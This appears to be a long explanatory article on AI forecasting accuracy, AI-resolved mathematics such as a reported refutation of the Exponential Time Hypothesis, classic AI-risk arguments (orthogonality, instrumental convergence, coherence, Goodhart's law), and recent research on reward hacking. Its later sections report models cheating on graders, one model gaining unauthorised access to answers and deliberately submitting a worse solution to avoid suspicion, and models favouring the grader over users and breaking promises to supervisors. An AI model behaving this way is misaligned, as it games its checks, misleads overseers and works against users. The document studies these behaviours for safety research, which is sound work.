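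Nobody can check the 2047 forecast yet. But a forecast that moved from 2060 to 2047 in one year had little basis, and anyone who relied on it in 2022 should have allowed for a revision of about 13 years.

### Forecasts that have come due

In *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Benjamin Todd (2026), who writes about AI, compared 18 months of predictions with results. He found that the general public and superforecasters, people with outstanding records in forecasting world events, underestimated progress the most. AI experts came closer but also underestimated it. Company leaders were slightly too optimistic, and what they expected in six months tended to take six to 18 months.

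Todd included his own forecasts. In August 2025 he joined a forecasting panel and predicted that AI's score on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems with known answers, would reach 32% by the end of 2026 and 97% in 2030. He expected faster progress than most of the panel did. Models reached 40% by the end of 2025 and 94% by September 2026.

The Forecasting Research Institute, which runs the panel, has published other forecasts in *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* and *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*. The second covers a survey that began in April 2026. The results in the table are Todd's.

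| Question | Forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Score on a set of hard programming problems | Median expert: 14% in 2026, 33% by the end of 2030 | 53% by the end of 2025 |
| Length of software task that AI completes 80% of the time | Medians of 3 to 3.5 hours by the end of 2026 | 3 hours by April 2026 |
| Combined yearly revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic | Superforecasters: $90 billion by the end of 2026 | $100 billion by July 2026 |
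| Share of work tasks done with AI help | Most forecasters: 4% by the end of 2025 | 5.7% |

These misses are correlated. Better models raise both benchmark scores and revenue, so someone who underestimated the general pace would miss on nearly every measure. Todd explains that in early 2025 it was unclear whether a recent acceleration would continue, and he often put his forecasts halfway between the old trend and the new one. If progress had slowed instead, company leaders, who have commercial reasons to predict rapid progress, would probably have come last. Eighteen months is too short to show which group has the best judgement in general.

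The ranking may already be changing. In the 2026 survey, the median superforecaster expected AI to complete eight-hour software tasks with 80% success by 2028, the median expert by 2030, and the public by 2037. Most forecasters had also correctly expected little effect on employment or GDP by now.

Many readers found the scenario *AI 2027* extreme when it was published in 2025. Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026), who helped create it, estimated in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* that measurable progress had run at about 65% of the predicted pace, and later raised this to about 75%. Todd puts it at 70% to 90%. The scenario predicted faster progress than occurred, but it was closer than most of the cautious forecasts.

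The largest error concerned mathematics. In December 2024, more than 1,000 AI researchers estimated when AI would solve a famous open problem, such as one of the seven for which the Clay Mathematics Institute offers a million dollars each. The median answer was about 2054, according to Todd. On 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic working with the company's Claude models, announced a proof of one of the seven, the Riemann hypothesis. He published a computer-checkable version of 17 million lines the same day (Pagel 2026, *What does it mean anymore to be a human mathematician?*).

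Researchers whose median forecast was 2054 still allowed some chance of an earlier date. If the chance was the same every year, a 50% chance within 30 years implies about 4.5% within the first two. Todd's estimate of 7% by December 2027 is almost exactly what the same assumption gives for three years. Events with a 4.5% chance do happen, but bad luck is a poor explanation here because the other forecasts erred in the same direction.

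### The Exponential Time Hypothesis

Computer scientists have also recorded beliefs about unproved mathematical statements, and in October 2026 AI settled one of the most important. It concerns 3-SAT, the problem of deciding whether n switches can be set so that every rule in a list is satisfied. Each rule specifies positions for three switches and is satisfied if at least one of them is in its specified position. Many practical problems, from chip design to scheduling, can be translated into this form.

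Trying every setting of n switches takes 2ⁿ steps, so each added switch doubles the work. Faster methods existed, and Williams's slides, *On the Strong Exponential Time Hypothesis*, list one from 1997 that takes roughly 2^(n − n/k) steps when each rule names k switches. With three switches per rule, that is roughly 2^(2n/3) steps. For 90 switches, this method cuts the work about a billionfold, but adding three more still multiplies the work by four.

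In 1999 Russell Impagliazzo and Ramamohan Paturi proposed that growth of this kind is unavoidable. Their conjecture and its stronger version are:

1. The Exponential Time Hypothesis (ETH): there is some number ε above 0 such that no method solves every 3-SAT puzzle in 2^(εn) steps.
2. The Strong Exponential Time Hypothesis (SETH): no single number δ below 1 is enough to solve the puzzle in 2^(δn) steps for every rule length k. As the rules get longer, the saving over trying every setting shrinks towards nothing.

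SETH implies ETH, so a refutation of ETH refutes both.

In *Some Estimated Likelihoods for Computational Complexity* (2018), Ryan Williams, a leading researcher on these questions, gave ETH a 70% chance of being true and SETH 25%. He gave 80% to P ≠ NP, the claim that some problems have solutions that can be checked quickly but not found quickly, where "quickly" means that the number of steps grows no faster than some fixed power of the problem's size. Williams warned that the numbers were not rigorous and that their order mattered more. On the blog Computational Complexity (2018), Lance Fortnow thought the implied 20% chance that P = NP was nearly 20 points too high. He argued that although there had been surprising proofs since the early 1990s, the theorems themselves "surprised no one".

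On 26 October 2026 OpenAI announced that its model had found a method that beats the ETH limit, with a proof checked by the program Lean. Scott Aaronson (2026) gives its running time as roughly exp(n/√log n). Because √log n grows without limit, the exponent eventually falls below any fixed fraction of n, which ETH ruled out. Anthropic's *A $2^{o(n)}$ Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026) gives another refutation, which one of the company's models discovered, and its method also counts how many settings satisfy the rules.

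OpenAI asked Williams to lead the outside effort to understand and present its proof. 许 (2026) reports in *OpenAI用AI反驳了支撑计算机科学近30年的基础性假设* that Williams recruited Impagliazzo and Paturi, who had proposed the hypothesis, and that they helped explain why it was false. Impagliazzo found OpenAI's first version of the proof completely unreadable, and the team prepared a clearer one before the announcement.

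### Which results lost their support

Researchers had used ETH and SETH to argue that many other problems are hard. The Institute for Advanced Study's *A Tutorial on the Likely Worst-Case Complexities of NP-Complete Problems* mentions consequences for cryptography, data structures and the question of whether basic fast algorithms could be made faster. These results show that if SETH is true, no method can solve a given problem in fewer than a certain number of steps.

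A well-known example is edit distance, the smallest number of insertions, deletions and substitutions that turns one string into another. Biologists use similar measures to compare DNA. The standard method takes about n² steps for strings of length n. In 2015 Arturs Backurs and Piotr Indyk proved that if SETH is true, no method can compute edit distance in n^1.99 steps, or in n raised to any other fixed power below 2. Their theorem is still correct, but SETH is now known to be false, so the theorem no longer gives any reason to think that a faster method is impossible. It also doesn't show that a faster method exists.

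In *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH*, Stefan Szeider points out that every lower bound that assumed ETH or SETH is in this position. Results that assume only P ≠ NP are not affected. Szeider also calculated that even the better version of the new method tries every setting unless the puzzle has at least 2^131071 variables and clauses (switches and rules), a number with more than 39,000 digits. No computer could store such a puzzle, so the refutation makes no practical problem easier.

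P versus NP remains open, but Williams's estimates have an awkward implication for it. If ETH is true then P ≠ NP, so his 80% for P ≠ NP consists of 70% in which ETH is true and 10% in which it is false. Once we learn that ETH is false, only that 10% and the 20% for P = NP remain, and the probability that P ≠ NP falls to 10/30, or 33%. If he had given ETH 60%, it would have fallen to 50%. Neither figure deserves much weight, because a method that barely beats exponential growth is still very far from a fast one. But the calculation shows that rough estimates can each be reasonable and still together imply a surprising conclusion when one of the conjectures turns out to be false.

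### How many open problems fell to counterexamples

ETH was one of many open problems that AI helped to settle in 2026. In *Quantifying the mathocalypse*, djbinder (2026) ranked open problems by how often papers mention them, and found that 32 of the top 100 had been resolved in the previous six months. That is more than were resolved from 1992 to 2025, when the most in any year was four.

Among the top 300 problems in djbinder's figures, counterexamples (single cases that disprove a general claim) made up about a fifth of the AI results, compared with a quarter of human results over the past decade. These figures do not support what some people suspected, that AI was mainly good at finding counterexamples. Leech, Fraser and Grietzer (2026) found a similar share in *On mass-produced math*. OpenAI reported results on 372 problems in October, and 78 of them (21%) were counterexamples.

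These figures do not establish a reversal rate of about 20%, because many open problems are questions to which mathematicians had no favoured answer, and some of the disproved claims had few believers. The count also leaves out other kinds of refutation, including the refutation of ETH by a new algorithm. The problems that AI has solved so far may also differ from those it has not solved. To calculate a reversal rate, we would need to know what mathematicians believed about each problem beforehand, but very few people have published lists like Williams's.

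### Believed conjectures and tested theories

Popular AI's *Did OpenAI just break a fundamental rule of computer science?* (2026) points out that ETH was a conjecture, never a law. Complexity theorists have not always distinguished the two so sharply. In *Truth vs. Proof in Computational Complexity*, Barak (2012) agreed with Aaronson's remark that in other sciences P ≠ NP would by now count as a law of nature, and warned against too much scepticism about unproved claims.

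There was real evidence for ETH, because a fast enough method for any of a large number of problems would have refuted it, and nobody found one for 27 years. But this evidence is weak if the searchers were unlikely to find such a method even if one existed. Sprenger and Hartmann's model of stable theories has the same weakness, because a long period without a rival means little if people were unlikely to find one. The people looking for faster methods also shared training and techniques, so their failures were not independent. The method that refuted ETH was an unconceived alternative, much as backpropagation had been in 1969.

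ETH could not have gained support from testing the way Newton's law did. Newton's law made predictions about particular planets on particular nights, and astronomers could have found them wrong. ETH is a claim about how the work grows as puzzles become larger without limit, and Szeider's figures show that the new method does no better than exhaustive search on any puzzle a computer could hold. Experiments with real puzzles would therefore have given the same results whether the hypothesis was true or false.

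## Arguments about AI risk and what they assume about how AI is built

Several of the best-known arguments about AI risk are older than today's language models. The people who made them had no highly capable AI to study, so they reasoned from assumptions about goals, choices and selection. A new dominant way of building AI undermines one of these arguments only if it removes an assumption the argument needs.

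### Orthogonality

In *The Superintelligent Will*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2012) proposed that almost any level of intelligence can in principle go with almost any final goal, meaning a goal pursued for its own sake. He called this the orthogonality thesis. By intelligence he meant skill at predicting, planning and finding means to ends. A search for the best plan can serve any goal, so an extremely intelligent machine might care about nothing except counting the grains of sand on a beach. Bostrom allowed a few exceptions, such as a mind with an urgent wish to be stupid, which might not stay intelligent for long.

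Some philosophers think that a fully rational being would recognise moral truths and act on them. Bostrom replied that his thesis is about intelligence, not rationality in that richer sense. He borrowed Derek Parfit's example of a man who cares about his future pain in the ordinary way, except that he is indifferent to pain on future Tuesdays. The man may be irrational, but he could still be excellent at planning. *Orthogonality Analysis and Metaethics* similarly suggests "efficiency" as a better word than "intelligence". This defence works, but it leaves only the modest thesis that intelligence doesn't guarantee good goals.

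The orthogonality thesis assumes almost nothing about design, because it is about which agents are possible. Bostrom also made an engineering claim, that a machine with a simple goal, such as calculating digits of pi, would be easier to build than one with human-like values. This is plausible if programmers have to write the goal themselves, since a program that calculates pi takes a few lines and nobody has managed to write down human values. It is much less plausible for a system that learns by imitating human writing, because hardly any writers have such a simple goal. In *Instrumental Divergence*, Gallow accepts as a fair concern that a machine trained for some task is more likely to have that task as its goal than to have an arbitrary one.

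### Instrumental convergence

Even if an AI's final goal could be almost anything, some of its behaviour might be predictable. Omohundro (2007), in *The Basic AI Drives*, argued that sufficiently advanced systems will develop certain "drives" unless people design them carefully, and that these can make an AI with a harmless goal dangerous. Bostrom's version, the instrumental convergence thesis, has four steps:

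1. The agent has a final goal that extends into the future.
2. Certain things would help it achieve nearly any such goal. They include continuing to exist, keeping its goal unchanged, becoming more intelligent, and gaining better technology and more resources.
3. An intelligent agent will recognise this.
4. It is therefore likely to pursue those things, whatever its final goal is.

Bostrom thought this could apply even to an agent that only wants to make 32 paperclips. After making them, it could use extra resources to keep checking its count, as long as this didn't require giving up anything it cared about.

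Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, objects to the move from the second step to the fourth. He notes that money would help him achieve many of his goals, but he would not rob a bank to get it because he also values fairness and other people's welfare. Arguments for catastrophe, including Carlsmith's, depend on the still stronger claim that many AI systems would pursue power far enough to disempower humanity permanently.

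Researchers also disagree about what belongs on the list. Southan, Ward and Semler (2025) argue in *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence* that instrumental rationality does not require an agent to preserve its goals. Gallow finds that it does create some bias towards preserving them.

### Theorems about power

*Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power* (Turner, Smith and colleagues, 2019) proved a version of instrumental convergence. Its agent moves among a finite number of states, receives a reward in each, and always acts to get the most reward. Suppose the agent can either shut down for good or enter a room and settle in any of three places, and only its long-run average reward matters. Whenever shutdown has the highest reward of the four, swapping its reward with that of any of the three places makes staying on best. So if every way of assigning four different rewards is equally likely,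 shutting down is best in only a quarter of cases.

Turner and colleagues define the power of a state s as the reward an agent could secure from there, averaged over many possible goals:

POWER(s, γ) = (1 − γ)/γ × E[V*(s, γ) − R(s)]

Here γ is a number between 0 and 1 that sets the weight given to later rewards, V* is the largest total reward available from s, and E is the average over goals. R(s) is the reward in s itself, which the agent can no longer affect. If rewards are independent random numbers between 0 and 1, shutdown has a power of 1/2. A position from which the agent can settle in any of n states, including its current one, has a power of n/(n + 1).

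The proof assumes an agent that always finds the best action. *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (2022) drops that assumption and covers any way of making decisions that depends only on the expected utility of outcomes. However, *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022) predicts power-seeking only to the extent that a trained system optimises the reward its developers trained it on, and whether it does so depends on the training method.

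Thorstad shows that the result also depends on how we describe the agent's options. Suppose designers replace the single shutdown state with "Dreamland", a large network of harmless states that the agent can never leave. If Dreamland has enough states, the same theorem implies that most reward functions favour going there. If a defender of the theorem accepts this, the danger has an easy remedy. If the defender replies that a sensible agent would see all the Dreamland states as much the same, then counting states is not a good guide to behaviour. This is a strong objection to the theorem, but it does not affect Bostrom's informal argument, which does not rely on counting states.

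Gallow asks what an agent would do if its desires were a random sample of all possible desires. In a single choice between two acts, it is equally likely to prefer either. With three or more acts, it is slightly more likely to prefer those that leave less to chance. Suppose two acts have guaranteed results and a third depends on a coin toss between two other results. If the strength of each desire follows the same bell curve, the agent prefers the coin toss about 30% of the time and each of the other acts about 35%. Gallow also finds a bias towards having more choices later, but none towards survival, self-improvement or resources as such.

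Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, finds more truth in the thesis. He defines power by the range of probabilities an agent can give to different outcomes. If one position offers everything another does and more, an agent with random goals is more likely to choose it. But many positions cannot be ranked this way. Suppose there are ten possible outcomes. In one position, the agent can rule out any one of them, leaving the other nine equally likely. In another, it can raise any one outcome's chance to 25%, with the other nine equally likely. An agent that dislikes only one outcome prefers the first position, because it is then certain to get an outcome it likes, compared with a 92% chance in the second. An agent that likes only one outcome prefers the second position, which gives it a 25% chance instead of 11%.

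Tarsney concludes that the thesis is most predictive for agents with a good chance of gaining nearly absolute power, which would help with almost any goal. An AI's chance of gaining such power depends on its rivals and human institutions as well as its design.

### Whether counting goals is evidence

Turner, Gallow and Tarsney all treat an AI's goals as if they were drawn at random, but developers try to train systems to have particular goals. Turner and colleagues concede in a footnote that some assignments of reward may be more likely than others. Thorstad (2024) adds in *What power-seeking theorems do not show* that we want to know what will happen given the choices designers actually make.

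Nora Belrose and Quintin Pope argued against this style of reasoning in *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom* (2024). Their main target was the argument that training will probably produce schemers, AI systems that behave well in training only to gain power later, because far more possible goals would lead a system to scheme than would not. Belrose and Pope answered that similar reasoning would prove that neural networks cannot learn. There are 10¹⁰⁰⁰ ways to sort 1,000 new photographs into ten categories, and a network that can memorise its training examples could in principle produce any of them. If all were equally likely, the expected accuracy on the new photographs would be 10%, but the network that Zhang's team trained on correct labels did far better.

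Evan Hubinger of Anthropic replied that they had counted the wrong things. Training sets a network's weights, and simple patterns may correspond to many more settings of those weights than complicated ones do. This is a reasonable defence of counting, but it means that nobody can get a probability of scheming from a list of possible goals without also knowing which goals training tends to produce. According to *Math for AI safety* (2026), a theory that could predict an agent's goals from its training would be an important advance.

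### Coherence

Many arguments about power assume an agent with a single consistent set of preferences. Coherence arguments are meant to show that capable agents will become like this. Suppose an agent prefers apples to bananas, bananas to cherries, and cherries to apples, and will pay a penny for each swap it prefers. After three swaps it has its original fruit back and three fewer pennies. In *Coherent decisions imply consistent utilities*, Yudkowsky (2017) used this kind of reasoning to argue that an agent that avoids such losses will act as if it were maximising expected utility. A utility function gives each outcome a number, and expected utility is the average of those numbers weighted by probability.

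In the 1940s John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern proved that an agent's preferences fit this description exactly when they meet four conditions:

1. Completeness: given any two prospects, the agent prefers one or is indifferent.
2. Transitivity: if A is at least as good as B, and B as C, then A is at least as good as C.
3. Continuity: if A is better than B and B is better than C, some gamble between A and C is exactly as good as B.
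4. Independence: combining two prospects with the same chance of a third does not change which is better.

Thornley (2023) objects in *There are no coherence theorems* that the theorem assumes these conditions and does not show that an agent that breaks them will lose out. Completeness is the hardest of them to defend. Suppose an agent cannot rank job A against job B, and A− is job A with slightly lower pay. The agent might swap A for B and then B for A−, which leaves it worse off. But it can avoid this without completing its preferences, by refusing anything worse than an option it has already turned down.

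Another objection is that maximising utility is compatible with any behaviour. A traveller who buys a return ticket pays to end up where they started, but the airline has not exploited them, because they wanted the trip. AI Impacts' *What do coherence arguments imply about the behavior of advanced AI?* notes that for any history of behaviour, some utility function ranks it above every other. So the conclusion that an agent maximises utility predicts something only if we already know roughly what the agent cares about. AI Impacts' *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior* accepts that any behaviour fits some utility function, but argues that there is still some pressure towards pursuing goals.

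The strength of that pressure depends on how an AI is trained and how much computing power it has. *Absolutist AI* (2023) points out that coherence arguments assume training that rewards only outcomes. If training also penalises an agent for breaking a rule, however good the result, the agent has no such incentive to give up the rule. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024) argues that fully coherent maximisation is intractable and not always worth the computing power it takes, since an agent that chooses among ten actions 20 times in a row has 10²⁰ plans to compare.

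### Goodhart's law

In 1975 the economist Charles Goodhart observed that a statistical regularity tends to break down once people use it for control. Writers on AI usually apply his law to proxies, which are measurements that stand in for what somebody wants, as cholesterol stood in for heart attacks in the early hormone trials. Selecting hard for a high proxy score also selects for errors that raise the score.

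Suppose each candidate's proxy score is its true value plus an independent error, and both follow a bell curve with mean 0 and variance 1. We pick the highest score among 1,000 candidates:

1. The variance of the proxy is 1 + 1 = 2, so its standard deviation is √2, or about 1.41.
2. The highest of 1,000 draws from a bell curve is on average 3.24 standard deviations above the mean, so the winner's proxy score averages 3.24 × 1.41, or about 4.6.
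3. Value and error have the same distribution, so on average each contributes half of the winning score. The winner's true value therefore averages only 2.3.

With a million candidates, the winner's score rises to about 6.9 and its value to 3.4. Harder selection still raises the value in this case, but the score overstates it by more.

Rare, large errors can do more damage. Suppose the proxy is exact for 990 of the 1,000 candidates and overstates the other ten by 10 points. The variance of the error is almost the same as before, but the winner will now be the best of those ten. On average, the winner has a score of 11.5 but a value of only 1.5, while the best of all 1,000 candidates has a value of 3.2.

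These calculations are the same whether the candidates are job applicants, chess moves or neural networks. The law requires only selection on an imperfect measure, so it would probably apply to a new kind of AI too, at least in part. The amount of harm depends on the sizes of the errors and the strength of the selection, so the law alone does not imply disaster.

### Writing down human values

The safest response to Goodhart's law would be a very accurate proxy for human values, but writers on AI risk long doubted that anyone could produce one. They reasoned that programmers would have to state a goal explicitly, that any statement short enough to write would leave out something important, and that a powerful system would exploit the omission. Thorstad quotes an example from computer scientist Stuart Russell in which a superintelligent system is told to cure cancer quickly and gives everyone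 tumours so that it can run more medical trials.

In *Evaluating the historical value misspecification argument* (2023), Matthew Barnett argued that language models had weakened this worry. GPT-4 could judge whether an outcome was good about as well as most people, even though nobody had written down human values for it. Developers could therefore use a model's judgements instead of an explicit formula. Thorstad likewise reports that the later GPT-4o rejected the tumour plan when he asked about it.

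Yudkowsky and others replied that they had always expected a superintelligence to understand human values, and that the hard part was making it care about them. Bostrom's 2012 paper partly supports them, because it treats giving an AI a goal that respects humans as a separate problem from making it intelligent. But Barnett had argued that we now have a usable statement of what people value, which many had expected to be very hard to get. He had not accused them of thinking that AI would fail to understand people. He seems right that we have such a statement, and his critics are right that it does not settle what a system will be motivated to do. Thorstad also separates moral understanding from motivation, but thinks that anyone who expects an AI to lack the motivation has to argue for that claim.

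A model's judgements are still a proxy for true value. If their errors followed a bell curve with a tenth of the variance of true value, the highest-scoring of 1,000 candidates would score 3.4 and have a true value of 3.1, close to the best available. If the model instead made a few very large mistakes, selecting only the top scorers would favour candidates it had badly overrated.

### Reassurance that may not outlast language models

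Steven Byrnes, who studies how future AI might resemble the brain, argued in his *Foom & Doom* essays (2025) that people should not take much comfort from language models. He thinks they get most of their abilities by imitating human text. A language model directly outputs the next word it predicts, so it picks up human habits along with human knowledge, whereas a person can predict what a thief will do next without stealing anything.

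Byrnes expects a different paradigm to replace language models. Its systems would learn mainly by reinforcement, trying things and being rewarded for results. They would choose actions for their expected consequences and could understand human values without sharing them. Byrnes thinks they would be ruthless by default because nobody knows what reward would make them kind. He also thinks such rewards exist, since something in the human brain makes most people care about others.

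Byrnes's forecast of a new paradigm is speculative. Developers already train language models partly by reinforcement, so the shift may be gradual. But his argument about reassurance does not require the forecast to be right, only that good behaviour learned by imitation may disappear if imitation stops being the main source of a system's abilities.

### A test for surviving a new paradigm

A claim should survive a change of paradigm if the argument for it relies only on premises that the new paradigm shares. This test resembles selective realism, but we can apply it before the paradigm changes because we can write down the premises now.

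| Claim | Main premise | Change that would remove the premise |
|---|---|---|
| Orthogonality | Skill at planning can serve any goal | None, given Bostrom's definition of intelligence |
| Instrumental convergence | The system plans for lasting outcomes and has no stronger aims that hold it back | AI that does only short, limited tasks |
| Coherence | The system has complete preferences, or training pushes it towards them | Training that also rewards following rules |
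| Goodhart's law | Somebody selects on an imperfect measure | A perfect measure, or no selection |
| Values are too complex to specify | People must write the goal down | AI that learns to judge outcomes from human text |

A claim that passes this test is about as probable if the framework fails as if it holds. Under the earlier formula for a framework that might fail, the risk of a new paradigm therefore hardly lowers our confidence in the claim. Passing does not make a claim true or important. The orthogonality thesis passes easily because it rules out so little. A claim that fails the test may still be true for some other reason.

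The test can also mislead if people list the wrong premises. Fresnel's contemporaries would have wrongly listed the ether as a premise that his optics needed. Overlooking a premise so familiar that nobody notices it is more dangerous here, because the claim that relies on it will look safer than it is.

Reassuring claims need the same test. Barnett assumes that AI learns from a great deal of human writing. A future system could do that too but get its motivation from somewhere else, in which case his argument would still support the claim that it knows human values, but not that it would behave well. Belrose and Pope's objection to counting goals does not depend on language models, so it should also apply to other kinds of AI. But their objection only removes one reason to expect schemers. To show that a new kind of AI is unlikely to scheme, someone would have to study which goals its training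 favours.

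## How those claims have fared on successive kinds of AI system

Researchers can now check some of these claims on three kinds of AI. Game-playing programs learned by reinforcement, with a score as the reward. Chat models learned from human text and then from people's ratings of their answers. Today's agents are language models that use tools and work through long tasks, and developers also train them by reinforcement.

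### Gaming the measure

OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016) describes an agent that learned to play the boat-racing game CoastRunners. The game gives points for hitting targets along the course, and OpenAI assumed that a high score would mean finishing the race. Instead, the agent circled in a lagoon, hitting the same three targets each time they reappeared. It caught fire, hit other boats and went the wrong way, but on average it scored 20% more than human players. DeepMind (2020) describes the targets as a shaping reward, which makes learning easier by giving an agent points for steps towards a goal, but can change which strategy is best.

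OpenAI suggested learning a sensible reward from many similar games, imitating people, or asking people to rate what the agent does. Developers of chat models use imitation and ratings. The model first learns to imitate human text. People then compare pairs of answers, and a second network called a reward model learns to predict their choices. The developer then trains the chat model to give answers that the reward model scores highly.

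Leo Gao and colleagues tested how far this can go in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022). They needed far more ratings than people could supply, so a "gold-standard" reward model took the place of human judges, and other reward models learned from its choices. As the researchers selected harder for a high score on a learned model, the gold score rose at first and then fell. For picking the best of n answers, they fitted the formula

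R = d(α − βd), with d² = ln n − (n − 1)/n.

R is the gain in the gold score, d measures how far selection has moved the answers away from the original model's, and α and β are constants that depend on the reward model. The gain peaks at d = α/2β and disappears at twice that distance. For example, if picking the best of 100 answers gave the highest gold score, picking the best of about five million would lose the whole gain.

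Independent errors that follow a bell curve would have slowed the improvement but not caused the fall, so some poor answers must have been getting very high scores. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) notes that other researchers found the same rise and fall with a method that uses no separate reward model.

It is less clear that human ratings teach chat models to mislead people. A 2024 paper reported this for reading questions and programming problems, but the ICLR Blogposts article *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF'* criticises the paper's set-ups and reports a failed replication in the one setting retested. The programming result is weak evidence about human ratings because the reward came from running the two easiest tests for each problem.

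Reinforcement learning on tasks that a program can score has brought back the boat-race problem, and agents can sometimes read the scoring code. In 2025 METR, an organisation that tests AI models, found that OpenAI's reasoning model o3 cheated in about 30% of attempts at one set of research tasks but in under 1% of attempts at a broader set. The model could see the scoring code in the first set, which probably explains much of the difference.

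Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) collect more recent cases in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*. In 2026, METR detected more cheating in OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol than in any other public model it had tested with the same software. Anthropic reported that Claude Mythos gained unauthorised access to a task's correct answers, then deliberately submitted a worse solution because a perfect score "would look suspicious if anyone checks". Højmark and colleagues also examined versions of o3 from partway through training. These versions aimed their final action at the grader, the automated process that scores the model's work, in 39–42% of transcripts from tests designed to reveal this behaviour.

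These figures depend on how tempting it is to cheat on the tasks and how much cheating the testers can detect, so none of them shows how often systems cheat in ordinary use.

Better measures can help, as Rosu and Wang (2026) found in *Training Alignment Auditors via Reinforcement Learning*. They trained an auditor model to look for hidden faults in other models. When they rewarded it first for alarming findings and then for finding a fault they had planted, it learned to manufacture alarming findings or to report conclusions it had not established. They had more success when a judge compared two investigations of the same model and some of the models had no planted fault. The auditor then matched a much larger model and raised few false alarms.

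### Seeking reward itself

A model that games a test may have learned to exploit only that test. Højmark and colleagues looked for a more general behaviour they call reward-seeking, in which a model represents its grader, including what the grader rewards, and acts on that representation. This matters because the theorems about power predict power-seeking only to the extent that a trained system optimises its reward.

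Reward-seeking is hard to detect because a model that tries to please the grader and one that tries to do what people want behave identically whenever the grader rewards what people want. The researchers therefore changed what the model believed:

1. They generated thousands of documents describing a world in which the grader prefers one coding style, such as single quotation marks, and users prefer the alternative. They trained one copy of the model on these documents.
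2. They trained another copy on documents with the two preferences swapped.
3. They gave both copies the same programming tasks. If each copy uses the style that its own documents attribute to the grader, the model is siding with the grader over users.

The documents had to present the grader's and users' preferences as conflicting, because a helpful model that learned only about the grader's taste might reasonably infer that users share it. The researchers tested the method on models they had trained to please a known party. It identified the right party in nearly every comparison, but a model trained to please users appeared to favour the grader slightly on three of the four tests.

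They then applied it to four saved versions of o3 from a single training run without safety training. Across 14 sets of coding tasks, the later versions sided more with the grader against users, OpenAI's leadership and European law. The results changed much less over the run when the documents set any two of those three against each other.

In another experiment, on honesty, the model had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain tool, but could complete its task only by using it. The table shows how often the model broke its promise.

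| Version of o3 | Documents say the grader rewards finishing | Documents say the grader rewards honesty | Ratio of the odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% | 2 |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% | 68 |

The late version's rate was already close to 87% before it had seen any documents, so the main effect was the fall to 9%. In this test, the late version's honesty depended heavily on what it believed the grader rewarded.

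The method also gave higher readings for two models whose training by Redwood Research, another safety group, had taught them to cheat on programming tests. On one coding style, the average gap in favour of the grader rose from 33 to 86 percentage points in OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b, and from 2 to 15 in Kimi K2.5.

This is good evidence that reinforcement increased reward-seeking in one run, but that run may not be typical. vigji (2026), in *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?*, tried the experiment on Olmo 3, an open model with published versions from before and after this kind of reinforcement, and did not find the effect. This may be because Olmo's training did not produce reward-seeking, or because the documents did not change its beliefs enough. Højmark and colleagues had to adjust their method many times, and warn that a negative result on a new model would be hard to interpret.

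Researchers have begun to explain why training might spread a trait that nobody rewards. *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* (2026) uses the Price equation from evolutionary biology, which in its simplest form is

change in the trait's average = Cov(w, z)/w̄.

Here z records whether an answer shows the trait, w is how strongly training favours that answer, w̄ is the average of w, and Cov is the covariance, which is positive if w and z tend to rise together. Suppose 20% of a model's answers show a trait, and these are rewarded 60% of the time, compared with 50% for the rest. If training makes answers more common in proportion to their rewards, one round raises the trait's share to 23%. But a trait that no answer shows cannot spread this way.

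In Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), Teun van der Weij and colleagues set out another framework for measuring these pressures and tested it on several models. *Physics of RL* uses a mathematical toy model to support the hypothesis that more varied training makes reward-seeking more likely. This might happen because variety divides practice among task-specific tricks. If 1,000 rounds of training all use one kind of task, a trick for that task gets as much practice as the general strategy of working out what the grader wants. If the rounds are spread evenly over 100 kinds of task, each trick gets ten rounds of practice, but the general strategy can still get 1,000. In the toy model, enough variety makes reward-seeking dominate even if it starts out very rare. The model can't be used to estimate how much variety that would take in practice.

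If the hypothesis is right, the standard remedy of varying the training conditions could make the problem worse. One game-playing agent learned to run to the right instead of collecting a coin, because the coin had always been on the right during training. Putting the coin in different places would penalise that habit, but it would not penalise a model for working out what the grader rewards, since doing so earns the reward wherever the coin is.

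Reward-seeking also does not guarantee good behaviour on tests. OpenAI reports that some models late in training recognised that their alignment was being tested but wrongly concluded that the test rewarded obeying dangerous instructions.

### Consistent preferences and inconsistent failures

Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, tested whether language models have the consistent preferences that coherence arguments predict. They asked 23 models to choose between pairs drawn from 500 outcomes, such as receiving a pet parrot or AI systems gaining the right to own property. They repeated each question, swapped the order of the options, and fitted a model in which each outcome x has an average utility μ(x) and a variance σ²(x):

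P(x preferred to y) = Φ((μ(x) − μ(y)) / √(σ²(x) + σ²(y))),

where Φ(t) is the chance that a draw from a standard bell curve falls below t. This formula predicted the choices of larger models better. Circular preferences made up less than 1% of the sampled triples in the largest models, compared with the 25% we would expect from random choices. When the researchers asked open questions, such as which painting to save from a fire, the largest models named their highest-utility option more than 60% of the time.

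Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, studied failures instead. They tried to find out whether a model that gets something wrong does so in the same way every time. They gave each model the same question at least 30 times and split its error into two parts:

error = bias² + variance.

Bias is the distance between the model's average answer and the right one, and variance is the scatter around that average. The study's measure of incoherence is the share of total error that comes from variance. This share rose with the length of the model's reasoning, or the number of actions it took, in every setting tested. On any given question, longer attempts were also less consistent than shorter ones. Among Alibaba's Qwen3 models, the larger ones failed more consistently on easy questions but tended to fail less consistently on the hardest, though the trend on the hardest questions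 was noisy.

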